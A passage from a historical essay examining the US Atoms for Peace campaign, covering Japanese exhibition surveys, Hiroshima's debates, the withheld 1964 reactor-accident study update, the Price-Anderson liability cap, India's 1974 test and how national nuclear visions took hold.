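This is better evidence about persuasion than most polls, because a change in fuel prices or a new government can't explain a shift that happens during a single visit. The increases are also larger than they look, because most visitors already agreed with the first two statements before the tour. Only 24% did not favour broad research beforehand, and 15% did not afterward. If nobody changed in the other direction, (24 − 15) / 24, or about 38%, of the visitors who had not favoured it changed their minds.

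But the sponsor ran the survey on its own premises, and visitors who had just enjoyed an afternoon with mechanical arms may have wanted to be polite to it. The telegram leaves unclear how many people answered, and whether the pollsters interviewed the same visitors twice or one group at the entrance and another at the exit. No one contacted the visitors a month later.

The visitors were also unrepresentative of the country. They had chosen to come or had been sent by their teachers. Students made up 45% of the audience, office workers 33% and industrial workers only 6%. Three-quarters of respondents already wanted broad atomic research when they arrived, so the survey provides little evidence of how the exhibition would have affected people who stayed away because they opposed it.

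The agency told Washington that the exhibition had been especially effective in overcoming fear, yet none of the four survey questions was about danger. The survey therefore can't show whether visitors left thinking that reactors were safer (masking) or only that the benefits were worth the danger (an ordinary trade-off). Visitors' opinion of the United States changed the most, but after a ninety-minute visit, 47% were still not convinced that the US was sincere about sharing its knowledge.

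The exhibitions' direct effect on national opinion must have been small. The agency put attendance in Tokyo at 350,000, and the *Yomiuri* claimed 370,000. Zwigenberg gives a total of more than 2.5 million for the campaign's exhibitions across Japan, which was less than 3% of a population of about 90 million. If support for broad research had risen by 9 points among all these visitors, as it did in Tokyo, national support would have risen by about a quarter of a point. Any large national effect had to come through newspapers, radio and conversation. The Tokyo papers alone gave the Tokyo exhibition more than 20,000 column inches.

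### From "more curse than boon" to a fall in fear

American officials were claiming success before they had much evidence of it. They stood to gain from a success, as did Shoriki, whom the CIA called PODAM. In the CIA's *PODAM/Japanese Public Opinion Regarding Atomic Energy* (1955), a dispatch sent while the Tokyo exhibition was still open, an officer wrote that the local USIA chief had generously credited a CIA colleague with the "turnabout" in Japanese attitudes. The Associated Press was preparing an article that credited the USIA. Shoriki wrote to Eisenhower that visitors had "lost all their bitter memories of the past". An unevaluated CIA report, *Atoms for Peace Show/Political Observations/Hiroshima Maidens/Emergence of Matsutaro Shoriki* (1955), adds that Shoriki had told several Californian newspapers that he was responsible for the exhibition.

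According to Kuznick, officials also reported that by early 1956 "atom hysteria was almost eliminated". But that April, four months after the Tokyo exhibition had closed, a survey by the US Information Service, as the USIA called its offices abroad, found that 60% of Japanese thought nuclear energy would prove "more of a curse than a boon to mankind". That result is hard to reconcile with a turnabout in opinion.

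The figure does not quite prove the campaign had failed, because Kuznick gives no earlier answer to the same question. It might have been 75% in 1954. The question was also about nuclear energy in general and its meaning for all mankind. A woman who had signed the petition against hydrogen bombs could reasonably expect better cancer treatment for herself, want Japan to build a research reactor, and still think the discovery of nuclear energy was a disaster for the world.

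Kuznick reports that the share of Japanese who equated "atom" with "harmful" fell from 70% in 1956 to 30% in 1958. This drop is the most striking figure in the literature on the campaign, and writers who believe that propaganda led Japan to adopt nuclear power can reasonably cite it. Kuznick's only stated source is "a classified report on the US propaganda campaign", with no title, sample size or exact question. The report was apparently about the propaganda's success, so there is some reason for caution about which figures it included.

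If the figures are right, they show a 40-point fall during two years in which American publicity intensified, but they don't show what caused it. The obvious comparison would be with a similar country that the USIA did not target, and there doesn't seem to be one. Some of the fear would probably have faded without the campaign, since the tuna contamination was two years in the past in 1956 and four years in the past by 1958.

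The fall could also reflect a change in what people thought of when they heard "atom". If they thought of isotopes and power stations instead of Bikini, they might stop calling it harmful, even if they considered the bomb and the reactor as dangerous as before. The campaign's organisers would have counted that as a success, since they wanted to separate the two. But the fall would then be weaker evidence of masking than it appears, because the people who had stopped saying "harmful" might never have had an opinion about reactor accidents.

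### Hiroshima, 1955 and 1956

Hiroshima provides a partial comparison, because people there debated nuclear energy both before and after the exhibitions began. In January 1955, the American congressman Sidney Yates proposed building a 60,000-kilowatt nuclear power station in the city. The mayor, Hamai Shinzo, who had survived the bombing, said it would comfort the souls of the dead. The local branch of Gensuikyo, a national council against atomic and hydrogen bombs, opposed the plan. Its main worries were that the reactor might serve military purposes or become a target in a war, and radiation was a secondary concern. The city's main newspaper, the *Chugoku Shinbun*, published warnings from scientists and doctors about radiation and nuclear waste.

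The Eisenhower administration did not support the plan. *Atoms for Peace in Japan* (2009), a study of declassified documents from both countries, explains that American authorities thought such an offer might look like an admission of guilt for the bombing. The agreement the two countries signed in 1955 covered only research reactors.

Sixteen months after Yates made his proposal, the USIA exhibition opened in Hiroshima's peace museum, which normally displayed the remains of the bombing. To make room, the city removed more than two thousand objects, against the wishes of the museum's director. This infuriated survivors, many of whom thought the city should spend the exhibition money on their medical care instead. Gensuikyo said it objected only to the exhibition's location. At a public meeting, a professor from Hiroshima University asked whether the museum was a shrine and told the audience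 to look at what the future promised.

About 110,000 people came in three weeks, many of them on school trips. Visitors used the magic hands to write the Japanese word for "peace" with a brush. A group of young women whose scars American surgeons had treated wrote that they arrived anxious and left understanding that atomic power could help mankind. A shopkeeper who had lost his parents and children to the bomb donated a television for the exhibition's millionth visitor in Japan.

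Moritaki Ichiro, a philosopher and a leader of the survivors, asked why the exhibition didn't explain what would happen to the waste or what operators would do if a reactor malfunctioned. But in August 1956, about two months after the exhibition closed, he spoke at the founding of Hidankyo, the national organisation of bomb survivors, and declared that atomic power must serve human happiness and prosperity. Hidankyo endorsed nuclear energy, and Moritaki later regretted what he had said.

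Zwigenberg takes the contrast between the two debates as good evidence that many opponents changed their minds. That may be too strong, because a power station would have exposed residents to the risk of an accident for decades, while the exhibition only showed them models and displays. A person could object to the power station and enjoy the exhibition without changing any belief about reactors. Several prominent survivors, including Hamai, had also welcomed nuclear power in 1955, before the exhibition came.

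The survivors' leaders also had political reasons for their endorsement. Hidankyo was seeking compensation from a national government that had given survivors nothing, and, as Zwigenberg points out, it could not risk alienating the conservatives who backed nuclear power. The public record of visitors' reactions is also somewhat one-sided. The *Chugoku Shinbun* was a sponsor in 1956, and it no longer ran a series of scientific warnings like the one it had published the year before, though it still printed doubts like Moritaki's alongside the enthusiasm.

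In *Japan, the Atomic Bomb, and the "Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Power"* (Tanaka and Kuznick, 2011), Yuki Tanaka concludes that most people in Hiroshima, including many survivors, came to welcome nuclear energy while continuing to campaign against nuclear weapons. When the city showed the exhibits again in 1958, at a fair that drew 917,000 people, the atomic pavilion was the second most popular, after space exploration. Zwigenberg found that the city had also made the peace museum keep a permanent display on atomic energy after the 1956 exhibition closed. The director protested that the museum was there to show Hiroshima's suffering, but the city did not remove the display until about 1967.

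### What Japan had already chosen

The order of events suggests that the exhibitions were not what made Japan nuclear. The lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed its first budget for reactor research on 4 March 1954. Fallout had landed on the *Lucky Dragon* three days earlier, but the boat had not yet returned and the public did not know. The budget's main sponsor was Nakasone Yasuhiro, a young conservative who had visited nuclear laboratories in California in 1953 and believed that without atomic energy Japan would "forever be a fourth-rate nation". By the end of 1955 Japan had signed the agreement with the United States and passed a basic law on atomic energy. The survey in which 60% foresaw more curse than boon came four months later.

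The politicians did not wait for the public to be persuaded. Eisenhower's speech may have influenced them, since Nakasone acted less than three months later, but he was already interested before it. Japanese scientists did not control the outcome either. Many wanted nuclear research but feared dependence on imported American technology, and the Diet's budget surprised them. *Atoms for Peace in Japan* describes the 1955 agreement as a step by which officials and politicians displaced scientists in nuclear policy.

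The Japanese press had supported peaceful nuclear power even earlier. Takekawa (2012), in *Drawing A Line Between Peaceful and Military Uses of Nuclear Power*, examined ten years of the three largest newspapers to test the common account that Shoriki and the Americans had persuaded the country to support it. On 16 August 1945, the day after the emperor announced the surrender, the *Asahi* reported that nuclear power might replace coal and oil. In a 1947 editorial, the *Mainichi* expressed hope that Japan would join a second industrial revolution. The *Asahi* and the *Mainichi* each sold nearly twice as many copies as the *Yomiuri*, and both supported peaceful nuclear power before Eisenhower's speech. The *Asahi* later co-sponsored the American exhibitions in Kyoto and Osaka.

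Even the *Yomiuri* did not always follow its owner's plan. In August 1954 it held an exhibition in Tokyo, with no American sponsor, that showed fishing equipment from the *Lucky Dragon* alongside displays on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its editorials praised the anti-bomb movement that Shoriki wanted to weaken.

Takekawa offers strong evidence against the idea that one publisher and one foreign agency invented Japanese enthusiasm for the atom. But some of the early enthusiasm also came from American sources. The *Asahi* quoted President Truman on the better world he said Hiroshima had begun, and until 1949 the occupation's censors limited what newspapers could print about the bombings. Editors who learned about atomic medicine but could publish little about radiation sickness lacked full information when they formed their views. They were better informed later. In January 1955, a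 *Mainichi* series warned that an earthquake might cause a reactor accident, but the paper continued to support nuclear power.

Newspaper editorials also don't measure public opinion, as Takekawa acknowledges. In 1956, after ten years of friendly editorials, 70% of readers still thought "harmful" when they heard "atom", so the coverage had probably not been enough to persuade them. The editorials do show that Japanese newspapers made most of the campaign's promises themselves and tied them to real problems. Japan had little oil or coal of its own, and its leaders blamed their defeat partly on backward science. Some people saw the bombings themselves as an argument for nuclear power. The physicist Taketani Mitsuo wrote that the victims of atomic war had the greatest moral right to do atomic research.

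Kuznick, who gives the American campaign more credit than Takekawa does, also names these motives. He writes that the Japanese wanted a modern industrial country and knew that they lacked energy, so they "allowed" themselves to believe that nuclear power was safe and clean. The two historians therefore disagree mostly about whether the campaign was necessary, and Takekawa seems to have the better case on the decision to start. Japan would very probably have built reactors without the exhibitions, and it bought its first commercial reactor from Britain despite the effort to show that America led the field.

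The campaign more plausibly affected the opposition. In 1955 the people of Hiroshima argued about radiation, waste and war in a newspaper that printed both sides, and survivors were among the leading critics. A year later the newspaper was a sponsor and the survivors' national organisation supported nuclear energy. Zwigenberg argues that Hiroshima's support for nuclear power explains much of the later failure to organise against it. Tanaka writes that the movement against nuclear power stations began only with the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, by which time Japan had built dozens of reactors.

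## What Atoms for Peace left out

Visitors to the exhibitions in Japan learned little about weapons or reactor accidents. Omissions like these hide a risk only if people would otherwise have known more about it or taken it more seriously. That is hard to establish here, because the American government was already keeping many nuclear facts secret before Atoms for Peace, and the public would not have known some of them in 1955 even without the campaign.

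A vision and the officials who promote it can mask risks in four ways. They can shift attention from a danger to something more pleasant (diversion). They can publish some findings and withhold more alarming ones (selective disclosure). They can arrange for someone other than a reactor's owner to bear the cost of an accident, so that the danger has less effect on the owner's decisions and on the price of electricity (moved liability). And they can leave safety judgments to an agency that is also responsible for promoting the technology.

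### Diversion and the weapons in Japan

The United States had about 1,200 nuclear warheads at the end of December 1953, the month of Eisenhower's speech, and more than 18,000 at the end of 1960, according to figures the government declassified decades later. People knew that the country was building more bombs, because Eisenhower had begun the speech by discussing them, but they didn't know how many. Secrecy law is enough to explain this, since Congress had created a special category of secret atomic information, "restricted data", in 1946. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* says that Congress strengthened the requirement to declassify such data in 1954, so the law became a little more open during the campaign.

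Japan offers better evidence that officials meant to divert attention. Japan Press Weekly's *US in mid-1950s used ‘peaceful uses of nuclear power’ hype* (2011), an article in a left-wing newspaper, quotes declassified letters between the State and Defense Departments. Reuben Robertson, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote that it "would be useful in reducing existing psychological barriers" if the Japanese appreciated American progress in peaceful uses, and that this would help them understand the "realities" of the military programme. He suggested an atomic exposition, among other things. The State Department replied on 18 November 1955, less than three weeks after the Tokyo exhibition opened, that pressing at once to place nuclear components of weapons in Japan was probably not feasible. In December 1956, Gerard Smith of the State Department was still advising the Pentagon to concentrate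 on peaceful uses "in the short run", so that Japan might later accept American atomic weapons and perhaps want them.

These letters show what some officials hoped the campaign would do, but not that it worked. In January 1957, newspapers reported that Washington might send an "Atomic Task Force" to Japan, and the State and Defense Departments had to jointly deny having decided to do so. The State Department's *Letter From the Secretary of State to the Secretary of Defense (Wilson)* complains of a "most unfortunate reaction" among the Japanese. More than a year after the Tokyo exhibition, then, they were still paying close attention to American weapons.

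The Japanese public did not know what was already on American bases in their country. In June 1955, Foreign Minister Shigemitsu Mamoru had assured the Diet that the United States had no nuclear weapons in Japan and would not bring any in without the government's approval. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Strategy Project* found that by November 1956, 13 American facilities there either held nuclear weapons or components or were due to receive weapons in a crisis or war. The count doesn't show how many held complete bombs, but it is hard to reconcile with the impression Shigemitsu had given. Military secrecy and his assurance would have kept people from knowing this even without the Atoms for Peace exhibitions. At most, the campaign could have made people less inclined to ask.

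### The accident study of 1957

Selective disclosure is easier to test, because scientists twice estimated for the government how bad a reactor accident could be, and the government published only one of the estimates at the time.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran America's civilian and military nuclear programmes. In July 1956, Senator Clinton Anderson of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC for a study of reactor accidents to help the committee draft an insurance law. Two AEC officials warned that on many points the available information would allow little more than "intelligent guesses". Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared the AEC's report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, by March 1957. It is usually called WASH-740, its document number.

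*Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, gives the fullest account of the study. The Brookhaven group imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 electrical megawatts, about thirty miles from a major city, that had run for 180 days, long enough to build up a large stock of radioactive material. They considered three accidents. If the material stayed inside the containment building, the sealed shell around the reactor, probably nobody outside would be hurt. If gases, iodine and 1% of the strontium escaped, between 2 and 900 people would die, depending mainly on the weather. If half of all the radioactive material escaped, the estimates ranged from 0 to 3,400 deaths, 0 to 43,000 injuries, and $500,000 to about $7 billion in property damage.

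Nobody could say how likely the worst accident was. Some of the experts refused to give a number. Others put the chance at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, and the scientists warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". They used the most pessimistic one for a comparison with road deaths. Assuming 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, the expected toll is:

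100 × 1/100,000 × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year

In a country of about 170 million, each person's yearly chance of dying this way would be roughly one in 50 million, compared with one in 5,000 for cars. The comparison is reassuring, and correct on its assumptions. But the same assumptions imply about a 4% chance that one of the 100 reactors would have such an accident within forty years, which sounds less remote. With the optimistic figure, the chance would be 0.0004%.

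Americans could have read all this in 1957. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, discussed the study at length in testimony to the Joint Committee that March, and Representative Chet Holifield used it to argue against the insurance bill, so the charge that the study was hidden is wrong. But according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later history of the subject, the study had only a slight effect on how Congress considered the bill. So few members stayed for the House debate that the chamber had trouble keeping a quorum. Inattention seems to have masked the study's findings, and the peaceful atom's favourable reputation may have contributed to that inattention. A simpler explanation is that most members left nuclear matters to the Joint Committee.

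### The update that stayed in the files

In 1964 the nuclear industry wanted Congress to extend the insurance law, and Holifield asked the AEC to update the Brookhaven study first. According to the minutes of its meeting that August, the AEC's steering committee wanted an objective report that would avoid two "pitfalls". One was excessive pessimism, "which might produce great difficulties in gaining public acceptance of nuclear energy". The other was too little pessimism, which might look like a whitewash.

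Some members expected milder results than in 1957, since engineers now had more experience and better safety equipment. But reactors had grown, and a larger reactor holds more radioactive material. Oyster Creek in New Jersey was to produce 515 megawatts of electricity. The Brookhaven team also set out to describe the worst accident that nobody could show to be impossible, and it declined to estimate probabilities or give credit for the new safety equipment.

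The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the update's worst case as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in property damage. The estimated death toll was about thirteen times higher than in 1957. The team assumed that every safeguard would fail, so these figures were an upper limit, not a forecast.

The AEC then tried to find a probability that would put these numbers in context. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that a contractor working from the short operating record could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean up to two a year. A second method put the probability between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion. Even at the higher probability, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might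 have had just one accident. The AEC's staff decided that both estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

Wellock writes that the update was "not secret", which is true in that outsiders knew it existed and asked for it. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to Holifield that the damage would be no less than in the 1957 study and might be substantially more. Holifield had requested the new study to inform the extension of the insurance law, but Congress extended the law that year without the detailed results. The AEC later refused requests for the update from opponents of nuclear power and from Senator Mike Gravel. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained it through the Freedom of Information Act in 1973, eight years after the work was finished. In 1980 the journalist Karl Grossman (1980) was still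 writing to the government for a single page of the file.

Ordinary secrecy explains little of this, since the update was about civilian accidents and the AEC had published its predecessor. Officials had a respectable reason to hesitate, because a death toll without a probability can mislead people badly. But they had accepted that problem in 1957, when they published the toll with admittedly weak estimates of its likelihood. The minutes also show that they were thinking about public acceptance before the scientists had calculated anything. This is the clearest case in the record of promoters withholding information about a risk for the sake of a vision. Its effect on the public is less clear, because anyone who wanted to argue that reactors could kill thousands already had the 1957 study, which Wellock calls the favourite reading of anti-nuclear critics.

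### How the Price-Anderson Act capped what operators owed

The government insured its own reactors before private companies were allowed to own any. When Congress opened the industry to them in 1954, Francis McCune of General Electric warned the Joint Committee that an accident might cost more than any contractor or insurer had. American insurers formed pools and offered about $60 million of coverage for each plant, four times as much as they had ever offered another industry. Manufacturers and utilities said it wasn't enough. In 1957 McCune told the committee that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden reactor near Chicago unless Congress passed a law to deal with the risk.

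Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Eisenhower signed that September, the owner of a large reactor bought private insurance that paid the first $60 million of claims from the public. The government paid the next $500 million. Beyond that $560 million, neither the owner nor the companies that had designed and built the reactor owed anything, and victims had to ask Congress for more. The table applies these rules to three accidents, the last of which is the worst case in WASH-740.

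| Damage to the public | Private insurers pay | Government pays | Owner pays | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $300 million | $60 million | $240 million | 0 | 0 |
| $7 billion | $60 million | $500 million | 0 | $6.44 billion |

In the worst case, victims would have received 8 cents for each dollar they had lost, unless Congress voted them more.

James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested the $500 million limit because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars, not because of any estimate of damage. Anderson thought unlimited cover would frighten colleagues who worried about the budget. The AEC had asked for unlimited cover, arguing that no particular figure had a "sound basis". In June 1956 it also told the committee that a full release of radioactive material from a reactor of Dresden's size could cause up to $900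 million of damage, but the committee kept its limit.

Reactor owners paid little for the government's cover. Under the Act they paid $30 a year for each thermal megawatt, so the owner of the 500-megawatt reactor in WASH-740 would have paid $15,000 a year for $500 million of protection. The private pools charged Dresden $250,000 a year for a much smaller layer of cover. Their lowest rate for each extra million dollars of cover on a power reactor was $1,000, and at that rate $500 million would have cost $500,000. The comparison is rough because the pools weren't offering nearly that much cover, but it suggests that the price of nuclear electricity didn't include most of the cost of insuring against a catastrophe.

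Holifield objected that the bill would let private companies take undue risks with public safety. He pointed out that "hardheaded insurance companies" had refused to cover reactors in full, and told colleagues that a vote for the bill was a gamble with lives in every city near a reactor. Adolph Ackerman, an engineer, charged in 1965 that the indemnity encouraged utility managers to give up responsibility for safety. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1965), which reviewed reactor designs for the AEC, replied that it had seen no evidence of this in its reviews. The committee was well placed to notice careless engineering, but less able to judge how many reactors companies would have built, or where, if they had been fully liable.

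Defenders of the Act make a good point when they say that it protected victims too. A utility that lost its reactor might go bankrupt, and without the Act its neighbours would then have had only the $60 million to share. They were clearly better off under the Act in accidents costing up to $560 million. In a much larger accident, they would probably still have collected more than they could have from a bankrupt company, but the Act took away their right to pursue a solvent one.

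The limit has since risen a great deal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the pool at more than $16 billion and says the original cap helped encourage private investment. But for reactors under 100 megawatts, the limit was still $560 million in 2018 (Congressional Research Service, 2018), although prices had risen about ninefold since 1957. Households near a reactor can't easily make up the difference themselves, because all ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

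Congress debated the Act openly, and opponents soon used it as evidence of danger. In 1964 John Saylor, a congressman from a coal district, asked why taxpayers had to underwrite an industry that insisted its plants were safe. But the Act removed a practical warning. If the insurers' refusal had stopped General Electric from building at Dresden, people who never read a hearing transcript would have learned that companies considered the risk too large to carry. After 1957 construction went ahead, and those people had no occasion to learn this. Eisenhower's vision probably played a part, since members of Congress agreed to share the risk because they wanted the future he had promised.

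### The AEC as promoter and regulator

The 1954 law required the AEC to encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers, while the agency continued to make bombs. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, said early regulation aimed to get into the licensee's business "as little as possible".

The licensing procedure gave neighbours little chance to object. From 1956 anyone could read a company's application in a public room in Washington. But the AEC treated its staff's safety analysis and its expert advisers' reports as internal documents, and it met with the company in private. Mazuzan and Walker call this "semisecrecy". An opponent could ask for a hearing, but in practice had too little information to make a case until the AEC had issued the construction permit.

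The weakness of the procedure became obvious in the summer of 1956, when the AEC granted a conditional permit for a fast breeder reactor, an experimental type that makes more fuel than it burns, on Lake Erie 29 miles from Detroit. The AEC's expert advisers had reported that they did not have enough information to be confident the reactor would be safe there, and the AEC at first kept their report from the public. Trade unions challenged the permit, and Anderson ordered a study of the AEC's licensing methods.

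Anderson then attached three amendments to the Price-Anderson bill. They gave the advisory committee a basis in law, required the AEC to publish the committee's report on each reactor, and required a public hearing on each application. The AEC thought that publication would make the experts less candid and that hearings would delay permits, but it accepted the amendments because it wanted the indemnity. The Act therefore gave people near a reactor a right to read the experts' assessment of it, while limiting what they could recover in damages. That right counts in the programme's favour, though it came from Congress over the AEC's objections.

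A regulator with no interest in promoting nuclear energy would also have kept some things private, such as trade secrets and unfinished drafts, but it probably wouldn't have worried that a pessimistic accident study would make nuclear energy unpopular. When the AEC held hearings on emergency cooling systems in early 1972, opponents accused it of silencing a staff witness who disagreed with its position. By then, even members of the Joint Committee were interested in breaking up the agency. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency took over reactor development and weapons.

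### Civilian aid and India's bomb

The risks described so far fell mainly on people near reactors or bases. Atoms for Peace also spread materials and skills that governments could use to make bombs. When a uranium reactor runs, some of its fuel turns into plutonium. A country that can chemically separate the plutonium (called reprocessing) can make a weapon from it.

American officials knew this well before 1953, and anyone who read the newspapers could have known it too. In 1946 the State Department's Acheson–Lilienthal report on international control warned that peaceful and military atomic development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, complained to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Eisenhower's plan would spread bomb material around the world. Smith, who wrote the 1956 letter about Japan,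 recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov understood the technical problem better than Dulles did.

Eisenhower answered that his proposed agency would guard the material, but governments began signing aid agreements directly with one another before the agency existed. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States agreed to sell India the heavy water needed to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but international inspectors had no right to check. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in 1960. An American company helped design India's first reprocessing plant, and more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United States.

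On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise of peaceful use. Canada and the United States had told India beforehand that they did not accept this interpretation. It had some plausibility, though, because the US Atomic Energy Commission had spent years promoting nuclear explosions for digging harbours and releasing natural gas.

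The vision probably hid some of the danger. Secrecy can't explain why people underestimated it, since the basic warning had been in print for a decade when India and Canada signed. The speech described a guarded international pool, which may have made direct deals with much weaker controls look safer than they were. India had able physicists and a national atomic programme that began in 1948, so it would quite possibly have built a bomb eventually without help, but foreign aid made the work quicker and cheaper.

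### Does civilian aid generally spread weapons?

One country's experience can't settle that question, and the statistical studies disagree. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which used more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that countries receiving civilian aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann proposes that aid lowers the expected cost of a bomb, so leaders in a crisis are more tempted to try to build one.

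Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) attributes the danger to a much narrower class of help, such as reprocessing plants, uranium enrichment plants and weapon designs. On this view, we can learn almost nothing about proliferation from an agreement to train radiologists. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that these programmes increase a country's technical ability, but argues that they also attract the attention of foreign intelligence services and give the country more to lose from sanctions, since it may depend on imported fuel.

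These results conflict less than they seem to, because the three studies measured different things. Miller studied power programmes, whereas India's plutonium came from a research reactor. Fuhrmann's broad count would include both CIRUS and a lot of harmless training. Governments that already want a bomb also have good reason to sign civilian agreements, so aid and weapons would be correlated even if aid made no difference. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying a few cases can change the result. The evidence that reprocessing and enrichment technology is dangerous seems solid to most people in this debate, but the evidence against ordinary civilian aid is considerably weaker.

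The best defence of Atoms for Peace is that it produced the agency Eisenhower had proposed. The IAEA opened in 1957, and after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, most countries without nuclear weapons accepted its inspections of all their declared nuclear material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, but half a century later nine did. American alliances and pressure probably deserve much of the credit, and the IAEA has missed things, including a secret weapons programme that Iraq pursued before 1991, partly at a site inspectors regularly visited. But without the agency, its inspectors would not have been in North Korea in 1992 to find that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples.

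## How visions become national policy, and how they fare after accidents

The American Congress and the Japanese Diet both passed laws to promote peaceful nuclear power when most citizens had barely thought about reactors. In the last chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, Jasanoff follows imaginaries (shared visions that have become part of a group's institutions) through four stages: origins, embedding, resistance and extension. She is mainly interested in how visions take hold, but the stages also help explain consent, because who can object and how hard it is to object change from one stage to the next.

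### From a few enthusiasts to a national programme

A vision starts with a small group that is trying to bring it about, before the wider society has accepted it. Stephen Hilgartner, who studied the founders of synthetic biology, calls this a "vanguard vision". Stopping it would take almost no effort at this point, but hardly anyone outside the group knows about it. Hendriks and colleagues found cases in which vanguard visions became collective fairly directly, though many never do.

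One vision that became national policy belonged to the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes. A BSLS review, *Jasanoff, Sheila and Sang-Hyun Kim (eds), Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017), summarises a chapter on how his personal plans for mining, farming and separating races in different buildings became the groundwork of a racist state. Most Africans who had to live in that state never had a vote on it.

During embedding, the vision turns into laws, budgets, agencies and buildings. Legislators can still vote against it and rival ministries can compete for the money, but other citizens mostly have to act through them. Ceremonies may give an impression of wider agreement. Rwanda's government, for example, planned to use information technology to rebuild the country after the genocide. When a telecentre opened there, schoolchildren sang and performed a skit about how computers would transform their lives.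 The children may have been sincere, but nobody had asked them to choose between the telecentre and an alternative.

Resistance often starts when someone proposes a specific site for the technology. People who ignored a speech about atomic energy learn that a company wants to build a reactor nearby. They have a strong reason to object and usually some legal right to, but the project already has a budget and a workforce. Some opponents offer their own vision. Hendriks and colleagues describe a dispute in which supporters of coal promised secure domestic energy and economic growth, while critics promised a fair and democratic change to cleaner power.

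In extension, an established vision spreads to a new place, where people can change it or reject it. Three governments adopted what was supposedly the same model of innovation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Britain used it for a targeted project at Cambridge University, Portugal for a nationwide network to catch up with richer countries, and Singapore for foreign alliances to make up for its small size. Austrians adapted the vision of peaceful nuclear energy to suit a neutral country, but voters later refused to let the country's only finished nuclear plant open.

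The stages need not come in this order, and they leave out decline. Hendriks and colleagues report a proposal to add a stage for when imaginaries die out, including what they leave behind in the landscape. This stage would help describe the American case, in which the vision of plentiful nuclear power lost much of its appeal while dozens of reactors built to achieve it kept running.

### The United States as the container of a dangerous technology

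In their 2009 comparison, Jasanoff and Kim argue that the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of nuclear technology, which might otherwise get out of control. They call this "containment". The word suggests the sealed building around a reactor, and it suited a government already committed to containing Soviet power. The state acknowledged that the technology was dangerous and promised that competent officials would contain the danger, so an accident would cast doubt on that promise.

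The accident at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, happened on 28 March 1979. Lanouette notes in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* that the reactor had been in service for only 12 weeks. Pumps failed, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, little radioactive material escaped, and most later studies found no detectable health effects on people nearby.

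Containment had largely worked, but officials did much worse at reassuring people. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) takes the title of its chapter on the second day from an assurance that the danger to people off site was over. The next day, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. About 140,000 people left the area.

The federal government responded by tightening regulation. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes stricter inspections, new training standards for operators and an overhaul of licensing between 1979 and 1985. These reforms are only weak evidence for Jasanoff and Kim's interpretation. They fit a state that had staked its reputation on containment, but one would expect much the same from almost any government after half a reactor core had melted.

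American opponents of nuclear power could go to court, but the Supreme Court repeatedly ruled against them. In 1978, nine months before the accident at Three Mile Island, it upheld the Price-Anderson Act's limit on operators' liability, which people living near two planned plants in the Carolinas had challenged. The same year it ruled that judges could not make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hold fuller hearings than the law required. After the accident, a residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that the NRC should consider the psychological harm of restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. In 1983 the Court unanimously decided that the NRC did not have to, because federal environmental law did not cover the fear of an accident. The reactor restarted in 1985. These residents knew what was proposed and could demand reasons for it in public, but the restart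 did not require their consent.

In an abstract for a later paper, published in the Harvard STS Program's *Work in Progress*, Jasanoff and Kim write that American energy policy "privatized the benefits while nationalizing the risks", which in effect erased the risks from public consciousness. That description fits the original Price-Anderson Act well, but it fits less well today, when reactor owners fund most of the compensation pool. And the people who brought a case about the risks to the Supreme Court were clearly still aware of them.

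### "Atoms for development" in South Korea

South Korean leaders presented nuclear power as a way for a poor country to become strong and rich. President Syngman Rhee spoke at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in September 1956. A physicist who led the early programme later recalled that Rhee asked him in 1957 whether the country could build atomic bombs. Park Chung Hee, a general who took power in a 1961 coup, tied science more firmly to economic growth. The authoritarian constitution he imposed in 1972 to stay in office included an article on promoting science and technology to develop the national economy. Jasanoff and Kim call this vision "atoms for development".

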